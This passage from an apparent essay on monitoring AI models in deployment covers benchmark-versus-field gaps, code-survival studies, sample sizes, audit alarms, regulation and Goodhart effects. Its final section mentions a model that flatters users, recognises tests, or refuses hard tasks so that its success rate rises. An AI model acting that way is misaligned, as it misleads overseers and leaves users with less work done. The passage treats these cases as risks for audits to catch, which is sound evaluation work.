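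Rejection can be an equally poor measure of a change's quality. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study of 306 changes that projects had not accepted. The most common reason was that nobody had followed up on them (17.3%), while failed automatic checks accounted for only 6.9%.

Researchers can leave out changes that nobody discussed, but then the choice of filter affects the trend. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only changes that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, and found acceptance rates of 68.0% for GitHub Copilot and 61.6% for an agent called Devin. Amplifying's more recent figures, which do not use this filter, are 80.5% and 61.3%. Joining the two sources into one series would suggest that Copilot had improved by 12.5 points and Devin not at all, though the difference in method may explain much of this.

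Users can also accept more of an agent's work because their standards have slipped. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions, users kept 56% of the agent's code when they shared the writing with it and 65% when it wrote nearly everything. But the code from the second group of sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more of the code because they checked it less, rather than because it was better.

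Checking whether code is still in place after a few weeks or months avoids some of these problems. Rahman and colleagues followed nearly 650,000 lines until the end of 2025. By then, projects had changed or deleted 34.5% of the human-written lines and 24.1% of those from assistants that a developer supervises, such as Copilot. For Devin, which works more independently, the figure was 38.0% when every contribution counted equally and 23.6% when every line did. The two figures differ because a single contribution supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines.

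The record should include the reason for a reversal, because a line may be changed even when nothing was wrong with it. Only 35.6% of the later edits to AI-written code fixed bugs, while 38.3% improved or extended the code.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the analysis in 88 ways to test how far their own choices had affected the result. Devin's code appeared to need changing sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when every line counted as independent evidence. But one edit often changes many lines in the same project, and allowing for this reduced the count to 3, no more than one would expect by chance. An evaluator who chose the method after seeing the data could have reported either result.

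Repeat requests arrive soonest, but they are the hardest to interpret. Users in *SWE-chat* interrupted, corrected or complained in about half of all turns. Yet an AI judge gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success, so much of this correction seems to be ordinary work. People who give up make no further requests, and their sessions may never reach the collection. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 if such missing sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero.

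Expert grading comes closest to measuring whether the work was good, but it is slow and needs a human baseline like the one in METR's maintainer study. It is probably best to record whether the work on every task was accepted and whether it was later reversed, and to have experts grade a random sample to check how reliable those records are as measures of quality.

### What the records of 2026 leave out

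No public source contains the whole record, though between them they cover most of it.

Anthropic's reports come closest for general use. They draw on samples of a million conversations and include the type of task and the user's experience. But Claude itself judges whether it succeeded. Anthropic checked these judgments against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and considers them accurate only in direction. A comparison with benchmark scores would also need success figures for each version of the model, but Anthropic's main figures are for tasks and products.

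OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026, broken down by topic, plan, region and age. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, and doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers were useful. A long series of such data could show that people's tasks had changed, but not that the model had failed at them.

Programming has richer records because much of it happens in public. The largest collection, AIDev, holds 932,791 changes that agents proposed to 116,211 projects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev does not show whether an agent worked alone or at a person's request. The collection also omits work that never became a proposal. Epoch AI's analysis of Codex includes only accepted changes. It found that engineers' most productive days had become more common, but a success rate can't be calculated from a rise in output.

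*AgentLogs* includes failures and records every step the agent took. Its two most common models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5, account for roughly 165,000 and 111,000 sessions. Both have benchmark scores, so work on comparing those scores with field performance could start now. However, almost all the sessions come from one agent, GitHub's own, and none come from private projects. Use of that agent also fell from about 3,000 sessions a day in April 2026 to about 840 in September, so the later model may have had different kinds of users.

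| Record | Most useful items | Main items missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Economic Index | Task type, user experience | Independent outcome, later reversal |
| OpenAI, Signals | Topics over two years | Outcome, business use |
| Epoch AI, Codex changes | Size of accepted work | Failures, corrections, later reversal |
| AIDev | Acceptance | Settings, abandoned work, human direction |
| Richards and colleagues, *AgentLogs* | Failures, tools, every step | Model for a quarter of sessions, private work |
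| Baumann and colleagues, *SWE-chat* | Corrections, who wrote each line | Users who did not opt in, some abandoned sessions |
| Companies' incident reports | Real consequences | Number of tasks without an incident |

### How many tasks somebody has to grade

Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of field tasks and an evaluator wants to notice a change of 3 percentage points in the next version. The usual formula for the number of graded tasks per version is

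n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the success rate (0.70) and d is the change to detect (0.03). The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (80% power) and a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. This gives about 3,700 tasks per version.

Detecting a growing gap requires more data, because the evaluator has to compare the change in field performance with the change in test performance. This comparison uses four success rates instead of two (the old and new versions, each in the field and on the test), and each rate has its own random error. If all four rates are near 70%, the evaluator needs about 7,300 tasks for each, or about 29,000 in total.

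Few benchmarks are that large. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the change in a score near 70% has a standard error of 2.9 points if the two versions' errors are independent. Even with unlimited field data, the evaluator could then reliably detect growth in the gap only if it were about 8 points or more. A larger benchmark would reduce this error.

Field tasks from the same user are not independent either. If each user contributes ten tasks, and any two results from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of tasks rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The simple comparison of two versions then needs about 7,000 tasks from 700 users for each version.

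Experts could hardly grade so many for every release. At 20 minutes each, the 7,300 tasks for even the simplest comparison (3,700 for each version) would take about 2,400 hours. An automatic judge is much cheaper, but its mistakes blur the difference. Suppose it recognises 90% of successes and 80% of failures. A real change of 3 points will then appear as

(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) × 3 = 2.1 points

and the evaluator needs about 7,600 tasks per version instead of 3,700 to detect it.

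A judge whose accuracy changes between model versions is more of a problem. If the new version's failures look more convincing, the judge might detect only 70% of them instead of 80%. Failures make up 30% of tasks, so measured success would rise by 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points even though the model hadn't improved. Experts therefore have to check a fresh sample of the judge's decisions for every version.

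### An alarm that starts an audit

A sensible alarm rule would have four steps:

1. Before a version comes out, the evaluator publishes the unit, the outcome measure, the mix of tasks and the growth in the gap that will trigger an alarm.
2. After an agreed period, the evaluator compares the new version with the previous one on that fixed mix.
3. If the gap has grown by more than the limit, the evaluator checks a second, separate source of field results.
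4. If both sources agree, an auditor examines the test.

The fixed mix prevents the most common false alarm, which occurs when users give a better model harder tasks. In the earlier example, live success fell from 78% to 70% for this reason. Weighted by the old mix of 80% easy tasks and 20% hard ones, the new version's success rate is 85%, the same as its benchmark score, so there would be no alarm. This works only while users still submit enough tasks of each kind. If they give the new version almost no easy tasks, a handful of results will determine 80% of the average.

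Requiring two sources to agree reduces false alarms due to chance. With the settings above, a single source will wrongly signal growth about 2.5% of the time, while two independent sources will both do so about once in 1,600 comparisons. Requiring agreement also makes real growth easier to miss, because two sources with 80% power each will both detect it only 64% of the time. Raising the joint detection rate back to 80% takes about a third more tasks in each source.

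The sources also have to be independent of each other. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) checked that no project appeared in both of its collections of programming sessions before pooling them. An evaluator should also look for shared judges and customers. Both comparisons will normally use the same benchmark result, so an error in that result will affect both, however different the field data are. Expert grades from the developer's logs and later reversals in customers' own systems would make a good pair.

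The alarm should lead only to an audit, because most of the developers that trigger it may be honest, as in the earlier example of 40 flagged developers. The auditor would test the model on new questions of the same kind and replay some field tasks to find out which part of the gap had grown, then look for memorised answers.

Some audits should be done at random, not only after an alarm. If a developer inflates every version's score by the same amount, the gap between scores and field performance doesn't grow, as Mitsubishi's false fuel data show. Random audits would also give a first estimate of how common gaming is, which is needed to judge how likely an alarm is to indicate gaming.

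### Who should hold the records

Developers already have most of the records, but they would also be the ones suspected of gaming the evaluations. A public authority would have less reason to hide a bad result, but a central store of people's conversations would be a serious risk to privacy. Customers know best whether the work was good, though each sees only a small part of it.

Dividing the job makes sense. The developer would keep the full records for a fixed period, and an outside auditor would draw the sample and have it graded inside the developer's systems. A public body would receive only the totals. Large customers, such as hospitals and software companies, would keep their own lists of outcomes and reversals, which the auditor could compare with the developer's records.

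Privacy rules already limit what companies publish. According to its global report on the Signals data, OpenAI releases some regional figures only where enough people are included. A similar threshold could hide much of a finely divided table. Twenty types of task, three levels of difficulty, two levels of experience and two versions make 240 groups, so 7,300 graded tasks would average only about 30 per group, and a minimum of 50 would hide most of the results. The auditor can avoid this by doing the weighting privately and publishing only the final comparison with its margin of error.

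Protecting privacy also makes the measures harder to check. Anthropic tested its measure of chat success on conversations in which users had sent feedback, because those users had allowed it to read the conversations. People who send feedback are unlikely to be typical users. It would be better to ask a random sample of users for permission and accept that some will refuse.

For its June report, Anthropic linked survey responses from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude through a system designed to protect their privacy. A similar survey could ask users a month later whether they had kept the work or had to redo it. Their answers would measure reversal for letters, analyses and other work that leaves no public trace.

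Outsiders can follow a trend without reading the instructions and tools around a model, which can be valuable and which developers may reasonably want to keep secret. The developer could give each combination of model, settings and software a code, such as "configuration 118", and assign a new code whenever any part changes. Only the developer and the auditor would know what each code stood for.

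### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such records. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. A law amending the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices.

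These duties would produce useful field records, but the records might not be comparable. In its proposal for the amendments, the European Commission proposed dropping the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan to give companies more flexibility, according to a document from the Council of the EU. If every provider chooses its own outcome measure, nobody can tell whether one product's gap is growing faster than another's. Most coding assistants and chatbots are also not high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 72 does not cover most of the models with the best-known benchmark scores.

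The final text of the amendments, published by the Council of the EU (2026), makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. One authority could therefore ask for both the benchmark results and the field records. The text also lets companies test more kinds of high-risk products in real conditions before sale, which could supply an early baseline.

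In the United States, medical-device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, normally within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. But a diagnostic model whose accuracy slowly declined might never cause an incident that anyone traced to it. The agency can order manufacturers to study certain devices after sale, and such a study could count successes as well as failures.

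American AI developers have mainly made promises. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Axios summed up the terms as an invitation to "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

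The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These auditors could draw and grade the samples, but only if their contracts gave them access to field records. The accord is voluntary, so it gives nobody a legal right to demand that access.

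### When the field measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law applies to field measures too. Once an alarm depends on acceptance or repeat requests, a developer has a reason to improve those numbers in whatever way is easiest. Optimizing for user feedback can cause problems even when no alarm depends on it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and later said that training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by rewarding agreeable answers.

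A developer could also change which tasks count. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 20% of its tasks are hard, for an average of 78%. If it starts refusing half of the hard tasks and the records leave out those refusals, its success rate rises to 83%, even though users get less done. Weighting by the fixed mix would correct this if the refusals were random, but not if the model mainly refused tasks it would have gotten wrong. The records therefore have to count refused and abandoned tasks as unsuccessful.

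Several other precautions make gaming harder. The auditor can choose which tasks to grade only after the work is finished, so that a model able to recognise tests can't tell which tasks will count. Customers' own records can reveal failures that a developer has left out. Evaluators can also combine measures that are hard to game at the same time, such as quick approval and whether the company reverses the work a month later. A flattering answer may win approval, but it won't prevent a later reversal.

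Later reversal is probably the hardest measure to fake, because it depends on thousands of people whom the developer doesn't control. But code that is too tangled for anyone to change will also stay in place for years, and a developer that optimised only for code survival might produce more of it. The expert sample should catch such cases, provided that someone other than the developer pays the graders.

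Heavier penalties for a bad result would give developers more reason to falsify field records. The correction proposed for cars, for example, would give a manufacturer a strong reason to tamper with the fuel meter. If a growing gap between an AI's benchmark scores and its field performance leads only to an audit, an honest developer loses little by reporting it accurately. A dishonest developer would still want to avoid the audit, so concealing or altering field records should carry a heavier penalty than a bad result.
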